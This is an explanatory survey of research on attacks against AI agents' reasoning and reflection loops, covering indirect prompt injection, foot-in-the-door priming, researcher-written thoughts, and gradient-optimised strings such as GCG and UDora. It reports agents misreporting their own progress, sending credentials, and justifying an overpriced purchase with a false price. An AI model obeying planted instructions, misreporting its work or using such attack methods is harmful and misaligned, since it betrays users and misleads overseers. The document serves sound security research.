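# Attacks that turn an AI agent's reasoning and self-reflection towards harmful actions

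## How agents reason, review their work and come under attack

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can send a message or change a file itself. Most agents write out some reasoning before they act, and many then review the plan or the result and revise it. Security researchers have published attacks that target this reasoning and review. The attacker supplies text that changes the agent's conclusions, without altering the surrounding software. The agent then takes the harmful step itself, using permissions that its user granted for ordinary work.

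### An email assistant at work

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier. The company that built the assistant has already given the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The model first writes some reasoning, which notes that the text of the message is missing and that the mail tool can fetch it. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the message. The model cannot open a mailbox, so ordinary software reads the tool call, fetches the message and adds it to the model's input as the tool result. The model then reasons about the supplier's text and drafts a summary. If the designers built in a review, the model checks the draft against the request and corrects any problem it finds, such as a missing delivery date, before answering.

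The system prompt, the request, the model's own reasoning and the supplier's email all sit in one running text, called the context, on which the model bases every further word. Labels mark who wrote each part, and developers train models to give some authors more authority than others, but models do not always behave as trained. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far the model should trust them.

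Now suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use almost this case to illustrate what they call attribution confusion, in which the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those a stranger planted in the data. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

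### Reasoning and review as aids to performance

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to reason through a problem before it answers or acts. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presented a way to get better answers to problems that take several steps. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer directly, the model gave 27. When its prompt included a worked example with the steps written out, it subtracted, then added, and gave the correct answer, 9. With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got the best score then known on a set of school mathematics problems.

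In one control experiment in that work, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no extra words. In another, it wrote its reasoning only after the answer. Neither method did noticeably better than answering directly. The gain from reasoning depended on words written before the answer, which the answer could build on. Developers later trained models to produce such text without any examples. These reasoning models first write a chain of thought, then a response that depends on both the input and the chain. Anyone who can influence the chain therefore has some influence over the response.

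Chain of thought alone gives a model no contact with the world. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, supplied it by letting reasoning alternate with actions: the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result (the observation), and writes the next thought. Their formal description is short. At step t the agent has a context cₜ, made up of all observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action on the basis of cₜ. ReAct adds every possible piece of text to the list of available actions. A piece of text chosen in this way, a thought âₜ, changes nothing outside the model. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

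cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought thus matters only through its effect on later choices, but that effect can be large. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct run completed 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best run of the same model without thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40% and 30%. Yao and colleagues also showed that a person could correct an agent in mid-task by editing its written thoughts. They presented this as a means of control, but an attacker would want the same ability. Their analysis of failures on a question-answering test hints that an outsider might influence an agent's thoughts through its search results. In 23% of the failures they examined, a search that nobody had tampered with returned nothing useful, and the agent's reasoning went off course and had trouble recovering.

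Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts themselves contributed to ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that neither the interleaving of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explained them. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. If that holds for a given agent, tampering with its thoughts should achieve less than the ReAct results suggest. Experiments have to establish whether written reasoning drives an agent's actions in each system.

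*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added review and memory. A component called the actor attempts the task, often using ReAct, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the score is poor, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The agent stores the note, usually keeping no more than three at a time, and reads its stored notes at the start of the next attempt. This is one form of reflection loop, a cycle in which an agent reviews its plan or results and revises them before going on. With Reflexion, a ReAct agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, the share solved rose from 80% to 91%.

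Reflexion depends heavily on its evaluator. For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests, and on HumanEval only 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the figure was 16.3%, and Reflexion scored slightly below the plain model. When Shinn and colleagues had the agent reflect without tests, its success rate on 50 hard Rust problems fell to 52%, below the 60% it reached without reflection. The agent could not reliably tell whether its program worked and kept making harmful edits to it.

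Both designs remain in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a ReAct actor inside a Reflexion loop, in which the evaluator scores the record after each action and the memory holds at most three notes. The weakness of self-review also remains. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran a frontier agent through 54 cycles of work on an open-ended task and measured each result with a simulated group of users that the agent could not reach. The agent described its change as an improvement in every cycle, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed level or got worse. A stronger judge read the full text of the work, yet 44% of the cycles it accepted were real losses. On a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge's false acceptances fell to zero. These pilot results from a single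 agent suggest that a reviewer confined to the agent's own text tends to inherit the agent's mistakes, even without an attacker.

Yao and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that an agent connected to the outside world might look up private information or take harmful actions, and they confined their experiments to Wikipedia and a simulated shop. Shinn and colleagues noted that more autonomous agents would do more damage if misused, and proposed that people might monitor an agent's written reflections to check its intent before it used a tool. Neither original design was aimed at security, and neither group tested what happens when an attacker writes part of the context.

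### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Developers give models guardrails, which here means any trained habit, filter or rule meant to stop a model from doing harm. Refusing requests for malware is a trained habit, while a program that blocks outgoing mail to unknown addresses is a rule that works regardless of the model's reasoning.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, usually to obtain forbidden text such as instructions for a crime. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, usually to make the agent take a particular action.

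The difference in aim affects how easily an attack can be detected. Forbidden text is objectionable wherever it appears, so a filter can look for it. But an email assistant is supposed to forward files, and its call to the mail tool looks much the same whether the user or a stranger asked for it. Qu and colleagues therefore describe the security problem of agents as mis-execution, meaning that the agent's actions depart from what its user intended, even if nothing it writes is harmful in itself. Method and aim are not always paired this way, however. A user can also talk an agent into a harmful action against somebody else by persuading it that the work is legitimate.

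Some hostile content contains no instruction at all. Qu and colleagues give the case of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads one that praises itself as the best work in its field. The praise gives no order, yet it may raise the score. They call this judgement manipulation and define its absence with a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. For any addition δ that has no bearing on the correct answer, a sound agent should satisfy

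J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted δ into the material. The definition is exact, but it is hard to apply outside a test. To know whether a sentence has any bearing on the correct answer one must know the correct answer, and a person who hands a review to an agent generally does not. A detector that searches for commands has nothing to find in such a case either.

Current products remain vulnerable to attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. Three months later, Boero (2026) discussed hidden instructions with five security experts at a French industry conference and reported in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* that even the best models could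 not yet ward them off.

### Why reasoning helps against crude commands, and what it exposes

A model that reasons before it answers can compare an order with its instructions, which gives it a better chance of detecting that the order came from the wrong source. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models since replaced by newer ones. They gave the models questions and web pages containing the answers, but planted instructions in the pages to print a particular word. As they allowed more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. A chain of thought from a related test shows how reasoning can help. The model had to multiply two numbers and ignore a marked block of text that asserted a false answer. Its chain of thought considered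 the false answer, identified it as part of the block to be ignored, and worked out the correct product.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in smaller open models. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time when it could reason for only 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 75% with 16,000. The prompt in these tests told the model not to follow any instructions found in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to longer reasoning giving the model more chance to recall and apply this rule.

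The effect of longer reasoning is less clear for forbidden requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues likewise saw little benefit when an automated attacker could rephrase a request until an answer no longer clearly broke the policy. Human testers, however, needed more attempts against o1-preview at its highest reasoning level than at its lowest (an average of 22.6, against 11.0). The model's prior training also matters. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds most robustness to models that are already robust, because it helps a model follow its security instructions only on inputs whose components resemble its training data. If so, an agent with weak training would gain little from longer reasoning.

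Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes induce a model to reason less, which left it more open to other attacks; o1-mini was much more susceptible than o1-preview. At all but the lowest level of requested effort, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning chains than in typical cases, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Some attacks also needed some reasoning to work. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model with very little computation failed to produce it, so the attack's success rate rose with added reasoning before falling.

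Wu and colleagues then examined the reasoning chain itself, counting a failure whenever the planted content appeared there, whatever the final answer contained. By this stricter measure, the robustness of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain the drop with simple probability. If every token has at least a fixed risk p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a chain of L tokens is no less than 1 − (1 − p)^L. With a risk of one in a thousand and a chain of a thousand tokens, that minimum is about 63%. The fixed risk is a strong assumption, because a model that has recognised an attack may become much less likely to go along with it. If a chatbot's reasoning stays hidden, a bad sentence that the model later rejects may do no damage. An agent that calls tools while reasoning is at greater risk because it may act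 before it corrects itself, and Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration of this danger.

Chu's survey traces the underlying weakness to the agent's planning component, which treats its own reasoning chain as ground truth. A small error at one step can grow over later steps. The agent may build the rest of its reasoning on a false premise that enters the chain early, whereas a crude command has to overcome the model's judgement all at once.

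### What an attacker can reach

Attacks on the same agent can demand very different degrees of access.

| What the attacker can reach | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The request | Writing to the agent as its user, and usually trying again after a refusal |
| Content the agent reads | Planting text in an email, web page or document, often without ever seeing the reply |
| The agent's memory | Leaving notes that the agent will read back in later tasks |
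| Output probabilities | Seeing how likely the model rates each possible next word, so that a near miss is visible as progress |
| The weights | Calculating how each small change to the input would alter the output |

A black-box attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker can also see its internals, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Access to output probabilities falls between these cases, as some services return them and others don't. Chu separates an attacker's knowledge from their position, which is useful because someone may have a full copy of an open model and still be able to reach a victim's agent only by email.

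White-box results need careful interpretation. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack that optimises the numerical vectors a model uses to represent words. They describe it as unrealistic because people with ordinary access to a commercial model can't set those vectors, but the test still gives some idea of the most an attacker could achieve. Keeping a model's weights closed offers only partial protection, because an attacker can develop text on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack.

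### How to read an attack success rate

Most of the evidence on these attacks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal as each study defines it. If a researcher sends an email assistant 50 messages with hidden instructions and it forwards the user's file in 10 cases, the rate is 20%. If the researcher instead sends each message five times and counts it as a success when any of the five tries works, the rate rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even though the agent and the attack are the same. This calculation assumes that every try has an independent 20% chance of success.

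Published comparisons have gone wrong in this way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an established rival. The study had taken the best of 392 responses for its own method but a single response for the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

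The judge, whether a person or a program, is a further source of error. If α is the true rate of success, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each. If it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one system, the measured rate there is 60%. With 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system was safer, when the whole difference lies in the judge.

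Studies of agents also differ in what they count as a successful attack. One counts a success when the model prints a set word, another when it forwards a file, and a third when it writes something its developer forbids. These outcomes differ in difficulty and harm, so a 30% success rate for stealing a password may be far more serious than a 90% rate for printing a word. Rates that measure different outcomes cannot be used to rank attacks or models. More reliable comparisons keep the goal, the number of tries and the judge the same and change one thing, such as whether the agent reasons before it acts.

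## The 2024 study that located an agent's caution in its first thought

In October 2024, four IBM researchers examined when a ReAct agent, which alternates written thoughts with tool calls, decides whether to obey an instruction planted in something it reads. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested a way to make such instructions more effective, then wrote part of the agent's reasoning themselves to find out why it worked. The models they attacked are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment on the agent's thoughts still matters because it directly tested how far written reasoning controls a harmful action.

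### A harmless request before the harmful one

The attack is named after the foot-in-the-door effect, a finding from social psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) summarises a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in which people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one.

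Nakash and colleagues proposed a counterpart for agents, in which the attacker plants a trivial request, such as a sum, alongside the harmful one. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website, and the agent reads a public bug report that contains both requests. It does the sum, then sends the site's administrator credentials to the attacker.

The researchers tested this on 510 cases from InjecAgent, an existing set of tests for indirect prompt injection. Each case aimed at one harmful action, such as transferring money. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, made up plausible tool results, so the agents touched no real accounts. The agents' standing instructions already told them to avoid risky tool calls and to ask the user before making one. An attempt succeeded if the agent called the targeted tool with the details the attacker wanted.

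| Attack success rate (%) | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 |
| With a harmless request (average of eight kinds) | 66.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 54.1 |
| With a harmless sum | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 |
| Harmful request alone, thought supplied | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| With a harmless sum, thought accepting both | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
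| With a harmless sum, thought accepting only the sum | 96.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 83.3 |

Across the four models, the harmless request raised the average success rate from 42% to 76%. In 544 further cases, where the attacker wanted private data, the average rose from 55% to 80%, though Mixtral's rate rose by only six points.

These rates leave out invalid runs, in which the agent broke the required format or called a tool that did not exist. For Llama 3.1, the share of valid runs rose from 51% to 89% when the harmless request was present, although Nakash and colleagues describe the share as stable. If invalid runs count as failures, the harmless request has a larger effect, raising that model's success rate from roughly 36% to 81% instead of from 71% to 92%.

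### A thought written by the researchers

Nakash and colleagues suspected that a ReAct agent weighs the safety of a request mainly while writing its thought, before it names a tool. To test this, they wrote the agent's first thought after the tool result and let the agent continue from there. In some runs they wrote that the agent would do everything the attacker had asked, and in others they mentioned only the harmless sum.

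When the planted text included the sum and the supplied thought accepted both requests, every model complied in more than 95% of valid runs. The paper's text reports compliance above 83% for the harmful request alone, but its table shows 78% and 80% for the two Llama models.

GPT-4o mini carried out the same planted request 9% of the time when it wrote its own thought and 95% of the time when the thought was supplied. A separate safety check at the point of choosing a tool would have caught the harmful calls even after a bad thought. The model's caution must therefore have operated mainly while it was writing its thought, with little added when it chose the action. Nakash and colleagues concluded that most of a ReAct agent's critical judgement takes place in the thought, and that the first thought after a tool result is the place to intervene.

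The agent's format partly explains this. Its instructions told it to write the thought, the tool's name and the tool's inputs all at once, so it got no new information between the thought and the action, and nothing prompted it to reconsider. Nakash and colleagues also suggest that agents trained on records in this format may have learned to follow each thought with the matching action. An agent that had to stop between the two might behave differently. The runs with the sum are harder to explain by format alone, because the harmful call normally came a round later and the agent had to keep to its plan until then.

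Two of the study's observations limit the claim that an agent's action follows the judgement in its thought. For the Llama models, about a fifth of valid runs did not end in the harmful action announced in the supplied thought. On both models, the supplied thought helped the attacker less than the harmless sum did without a supplied thought. A thought worded by someone else may influence a model less than one it generated, but the experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary failures such as calling the right tool with the wrong details. Some agents also wrote doubts or even objections into their own thoughts but still carried out the attack, taking the next step named in the thought.

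The experiment is unrealistic as an attack because an outsider can write into an email or a bug report, but normally only the model writes its own thoughts. Some later attacks get round this by making outside text pass for the model's thoughts. The 95% figure measures how little caution remains once a bad thought is in place. The rates for planted requests without a supplied thought show what an attacker achieved.

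### When the decision forms

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found a way to locate the decision without writing any thoughts for the agent. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work and travel. They replayed each task exactly up to the point where the agent had just read a planted instruction, then let it continue four or eight separate times. If every continuation from one such state ended the same way, the matter was already settled at reading. If they differed, something later had settled it. Let p(s) be the chance that the agent complies from state s, and ȳ its overall rate of compliance. The share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at reading is

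V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V equals 1 if each state always or never leads to compliance, and 0 if all states carry the same risk.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore moved part of the decision later, which supports Nakash and colleagues' general account of where the decision happens. But the decision formed gradually. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was fixed at reading, 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70%. For the later figures, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning short and had the agent continue from the cut several times. This resembles the supplied-thought experiment, except that the model itself had written the retained words.

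They also found that recognising an attack early did not determine the outcome. In banking states where the outcome varied, most runs that complied discussed the planted instruction, as did nearly half of those that resisted. In one run, the attacker wanted a password changed. The first half of the agent's reasoning never mentioned a password, yet that run and all four continuations from its midpoint changed it. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites work on poorly aligned reasoning models that keep a strong internal tendency to refuse through most of their thinking, then lose much of it just before they answer.

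The effect of reasoning varied widely by model. It lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% on a small Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Although an agent's caution may well depend on its reasoning, adding more reasoning does not always make it more cautious.

### Whether commitment explains the effect

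In people, the foot-in-the-door effect depends on having already agreed to something. Nakash and colleagues ran a control that bears on whether this is also true of agents. They varied where the harmless request appeared in the planted text and whether the agent was told to carry it out before or after the harmful one. The conference version of the paper (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 42% for the harmful request alone and 82% when the harmless one came first. When the harmless request appeared last and was to be carried out last, the agent had not yet complied with anything, but the average success rate was still 64%. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on prior compliance.

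In another control, the harmless request called for a tool that the agent did not have. Average success was 47%, slightly above the 42% for the harmful request alone. The study counted runs in which the agent tried to call the missing tool as invalid and left them out of the rate, so the control excluded some runs in which the agent had accepted the harmless request. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the harmless request has no effect unless the agent can carry it out.

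Tests on chatbots have produced mixed results. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked three newer reasoning models for help making regulated drugs. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model had first answered an easier request of the same kind. They say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but suggest that models learn patterns of human consistency from their training text. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that answering one harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models tested, by 18 percentage points on average. Jordan's target requests were for contentious opinions about institutions, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they do show that a small act of compliance does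 not always make a model more compliant.

Continuation is a simpler explanation for the supplied-thought result. A language model extends the text it has and tends to keep going in the direction that text started. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. The safest of five related models gave safe answers 72% of the time on its own and 35% when it continued from the least safe model's reasoning. The least safe model improved from 14% to 51% when it continued from the safest model's reasoning. Continuation explains both changes, while commitment to an earlier act of compliance cannot explain the improvement. The model also need not have misjudged the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), models whose replies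 had been started for them still registered harmful requests internally as harmful while complying with them.

Continuation does less to explain why an unrelated sum helps the attacker before anyone has supplied a thought. "Commitment" fairly describes the pattern when the sum comes first, but the controls give little reason to think commitment causes it.

### Three ways of checking the thought

Nakash and colleagues had located the agent's caution in its thought, so they put their defences there too. The simplest was an added instruction telling the agent to assess the safety of each thought after writing it. Against the attack that paired a harmful request with an arithmetic problem, this instruction changed the success rate by less than five percentage points on every model, and on Mixtral the rate went up.

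The other two defences used a separate reviewer, which read the thought that followed a tool result and could stop the agent before it acted. One looked only for hesitation. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts, but the attack still succeeded in 62% to 86% of valid runs because many agents went along with the attacker without expressing doubt. The other judged whether it was safe and appropriate to proceed, and cut the success rate to between 2% and 13%.

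The stronger reviewer also stopped 16% of the harmless thoughts. If each check carried that risk independently, a legitimate task with five tool results would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.84⁵). Nakash and colleagues warn that people who receive many false alarms may start ignoring them. The low success rates may also overstate how well the reviewer works, because its instructions included worked examples of agents obeying requests planted in calendar entries and code repositories, the kind of attack tested.

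Training can target the same weakness. Peng and colleagues gave models unsafe reasoning to continue from and rewarded them for still reaching a safe answer. For harmless requests, they supplied overcautious reasoning that the models had to overcome. On harmful requests paired with unsafe reasoning, the resulting models scored 24% higher on safety than models trained by other methods. These tests covered written answers, so they don't show whether the training would stop a harmful tool call.

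### Newer models

No direct replication of the foot-in-the-door experiment on agents built from 2025 or 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest test, in Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), used only 20 scenarios and no preliminary harmless request. When the planted instruction appeared in the first tool result, GPT-4o mini obeyed it in 12 scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, in none. This was partly because Haiku called few tools and so often never read the planted text. GPT-4o mini's 60% is also far above the 9% that Nakash and colleagues measured for a plain injection on the same model. Rashidi's instructions were worded as urgent system or administrator messages. With plain wording the rate fell to 25%, although with only 20 scenarios that gap could be due to chance.

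## Optimised strings that follow the agent's own reasoning

In their experiment, Nakash and colleagues wrote the agent's thoughts for it. An outside attacker can't do that, but may be able to plant text that leads the model to write the wanted thought itself. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) automates the search for such text. The search produces adversarial strings, which are selected because they change a model's behaviour and which people often cannot read. The method builds on an older technique for attacking chatbots, but targets the reasoning of the particular agent under attack.

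### Searching through text with gradients

An attacker who can see a model's output probabilities can measure how close an input comes to producing a particular output. If x is the ordinary input, s the attacker's string and y the output the attacker wants, the usual measure is

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

which falls as y becomes more likely. The attacker searches for a string that makes L as low as possible.

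Testing every possible change would take far too long. For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million ways to change one token, and each would need its own run of the model. Gradients reduce this work by showing how L would respond to a tiny change in each of the numbers that represent the input. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, but a white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates gradients for the input.

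Tokens, however, cannot change by tiny amounts, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps might help. The attacker tests a shortlist of swaps on the model, keeps the best and repeats. L does not reward readable text, so the result usually looks like noise.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made this kind of search work reliably against chatbots. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string that makes the model open its reply by agreeing to the request. They expected that a model that had begun to agree would continue, much as models in the previous section continued reasoning that someone else had started. On Vicuna, an open chatbot, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for an earlier gradient method, AutoPrompt. *Towards Hijacking the Actions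 of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a similar search can also target the software that selects stored documents for a model to read, but that is an attack on memory rather than reasoning.

### Why a fixed opening suits agents badly

GCG optimises a string to make the model begin its reply with a target phrase that agrees to the request. An agent usually begins with reasoning, and may write several paragraphs before it calls a tool. A string that forces immediate agreement therefore has to override the format the agent's developers chose. Even if it succeeds, the agent may reconsider in the reasoning that follows.

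The wording of the opening phrase is a further problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, agents differ in style according to their model, system prompt and task. One might begin by restating the user's request and another by listing the search results. A phrase that is natural for one agent may be very unlikely from another, and an attacker who insists on it makes the optimised string needlessly hard to find.

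*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on agents in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The target was a fixed sentence in which the agent announced the harmful action. The attack succeeded about 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whereas studies of chatbot jailbreaks often report success rates above 80%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of getting an agent to make a specific tool call with the right details, so the fixed sentence may be only part of the explanation.

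### A goal that moves with the agent's reasoning

UDora uses the agent's own reasoning to optimise an attack string. The researchers run the agent with a starting string and record its reasoning. They then edit a copy of that reasoning to mention the attacker's target, such as a product number or the name of a tool, and adjust the string to make the mention more likely. The new string changes the agent's reasoning, so they run the agent again and edit the new version in the same way. They repeat this until the agent names the target without any edits and acts on it. The edited reasoning is used only as a goal for the search, and the victim's agent sees just the finished string.

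One of Zhang and colleagues' examples uses *WebShop* (2022), a simulated shopping site built to test whether an agent can buy a product that matches written instructions. They turned it into a security test by adding a string to the title of a product that broke the user's limits. The user wants a set of two mesh laundry bags for less than $50, and the attacker's listing offers such a set for $22,050.21.

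At first, the agent found nothing suitable and went back to the search page. After several rounds of optimisation, it wrote that a legitimate set matched the request, and clicked on that. The researchers replaced the product number in this sentence with the attacker's and used the result as the next goal. By the end, the agent wrote the sentence with the attacker's number in it, added that the price was $15.99 and therefore within the limit, and selected the $22,050.21 bags. The $15.99 price belonged to another listing. The choice would have looked sensible to someone who read only the agent's reasoning.

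In another example, a user asks whether a colleague is free on a certain afternoon, and the calendar entry contains a planted request to deposit money with Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Before the planted text was optimised, the agent recognised the request as unrelated and decided to ignore it. Afterwards, it reasoned that it should make sure the entry was not a deposit request, and called the deposit tool for $2,000 to check, without ever accepting the request as an instruction.

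The stated reasons in these examples may not have caused the actions. The search makes the target's name more likely wherever it fits, which can include the line where the agent names its tool. The model may then have written a plausible explanation to fit a name that the string had already made very likely. Either way, the agent's written reasoning gave little warning of the attack.

### Results on two small open models

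Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and on Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, both released in 2024. In addition to WebShop, they used two sets of security tests. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 tasks in which the user openly asks for something harmful, such as fraud or harassment, and the agent has simulated tools to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues used 100 cases from InjecAgent, 60 from WebShop and 176 from AgentHarm (44 requests in four versions each).

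| Attack success rate (%) | InjecAgent, Llama | InjecAgent, Ministral | WebShop, Llama | WebShop, Ministral | AgentHarm, Llama | AgentHarm, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added attack text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 81.8 |
| Handwritten attack | 57 | 2 | 8.5 | 28.25 | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| GCG | 77 | 50 | 15 | 51.75 | 60.8 | 99.4 |
| UDora, better single mode | 93 | 72 | 56.75 | 81.75 | 89.2 | 100 |
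| UDora, any mode or setting | 99 | 97 | 61.75 | 91.5 | 97.7 | 100 |

UDora had the highest rate in every column. Its largest advantage over GCG on Llama was on WebShop, where the agent has to compare products before it acts. On AgentHarm, the paper's text gives UDora's lead over GCG on Llama as 46.9 percentage points, but the lead calculated from its table is 36.9.

WebShop results varied widely around the average. When the attacker's product was wrong in a single attribute, such as the brand, Llama chose it in 87% of cases. When the product was in the wrong category and absurdly priced, Llama chose it in 13% of cases (two of 15), while Ministral still did so in 73%. At least on Llama, the strings worked much better when the attacker's product was a near match than when it was an obvious mismatch.

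### What the headline figures count

The rates in the bottom row are less comparable with GCG's than they look. UDora has two search modes, and the researchers ran each with four settings. The bottom row counts a case as a success if any of these variants worked, while GCG was run in only one variant. This is a milder form of the unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

The 93% for InjecAgent on Llama combines the best results for the benchmark's two kinds of attack, which came from different settings. The best rate for any one setting was 92%.

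The extra tries made a considerable difference. In one of UDora's modes, each setting succeeded in 75% to 81% of the InjecAgent cases on Llama, but at least one of the four succeeded in 96%. Repetition alone could account for this gain, since four independent tries at those rates would succeed at least once in more than 99% of cases. Zhang and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the settings succeed on different cases. When GCG is compared with UDora's better single mode, UDora's lead on InjecAgent with Ministral falls from 47 points to 22. On WebShop with Llama, the lead falls only from about 47 points to 42, so the shopping result is stronger evidence for the method.

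On InjecAgent, the success rate without an attack is 0% because the researchers kept only the cases in which the agent had ignored the plain planted instruction. This made the cases harder than average for UDora, but it also means that the rise from 0% to 99% doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

The definition of success was also looser than the original one. For data theft, Zhan and colleagues required the agent to collect the private data and then send it to the attacker, but Zhang and colleagues scored only the collection. The effect of this difference depends on the model. In the original tests, after collecting the data, GPT-4 sent it to the attacker in 98% of cases and Claude 2 in 58%.

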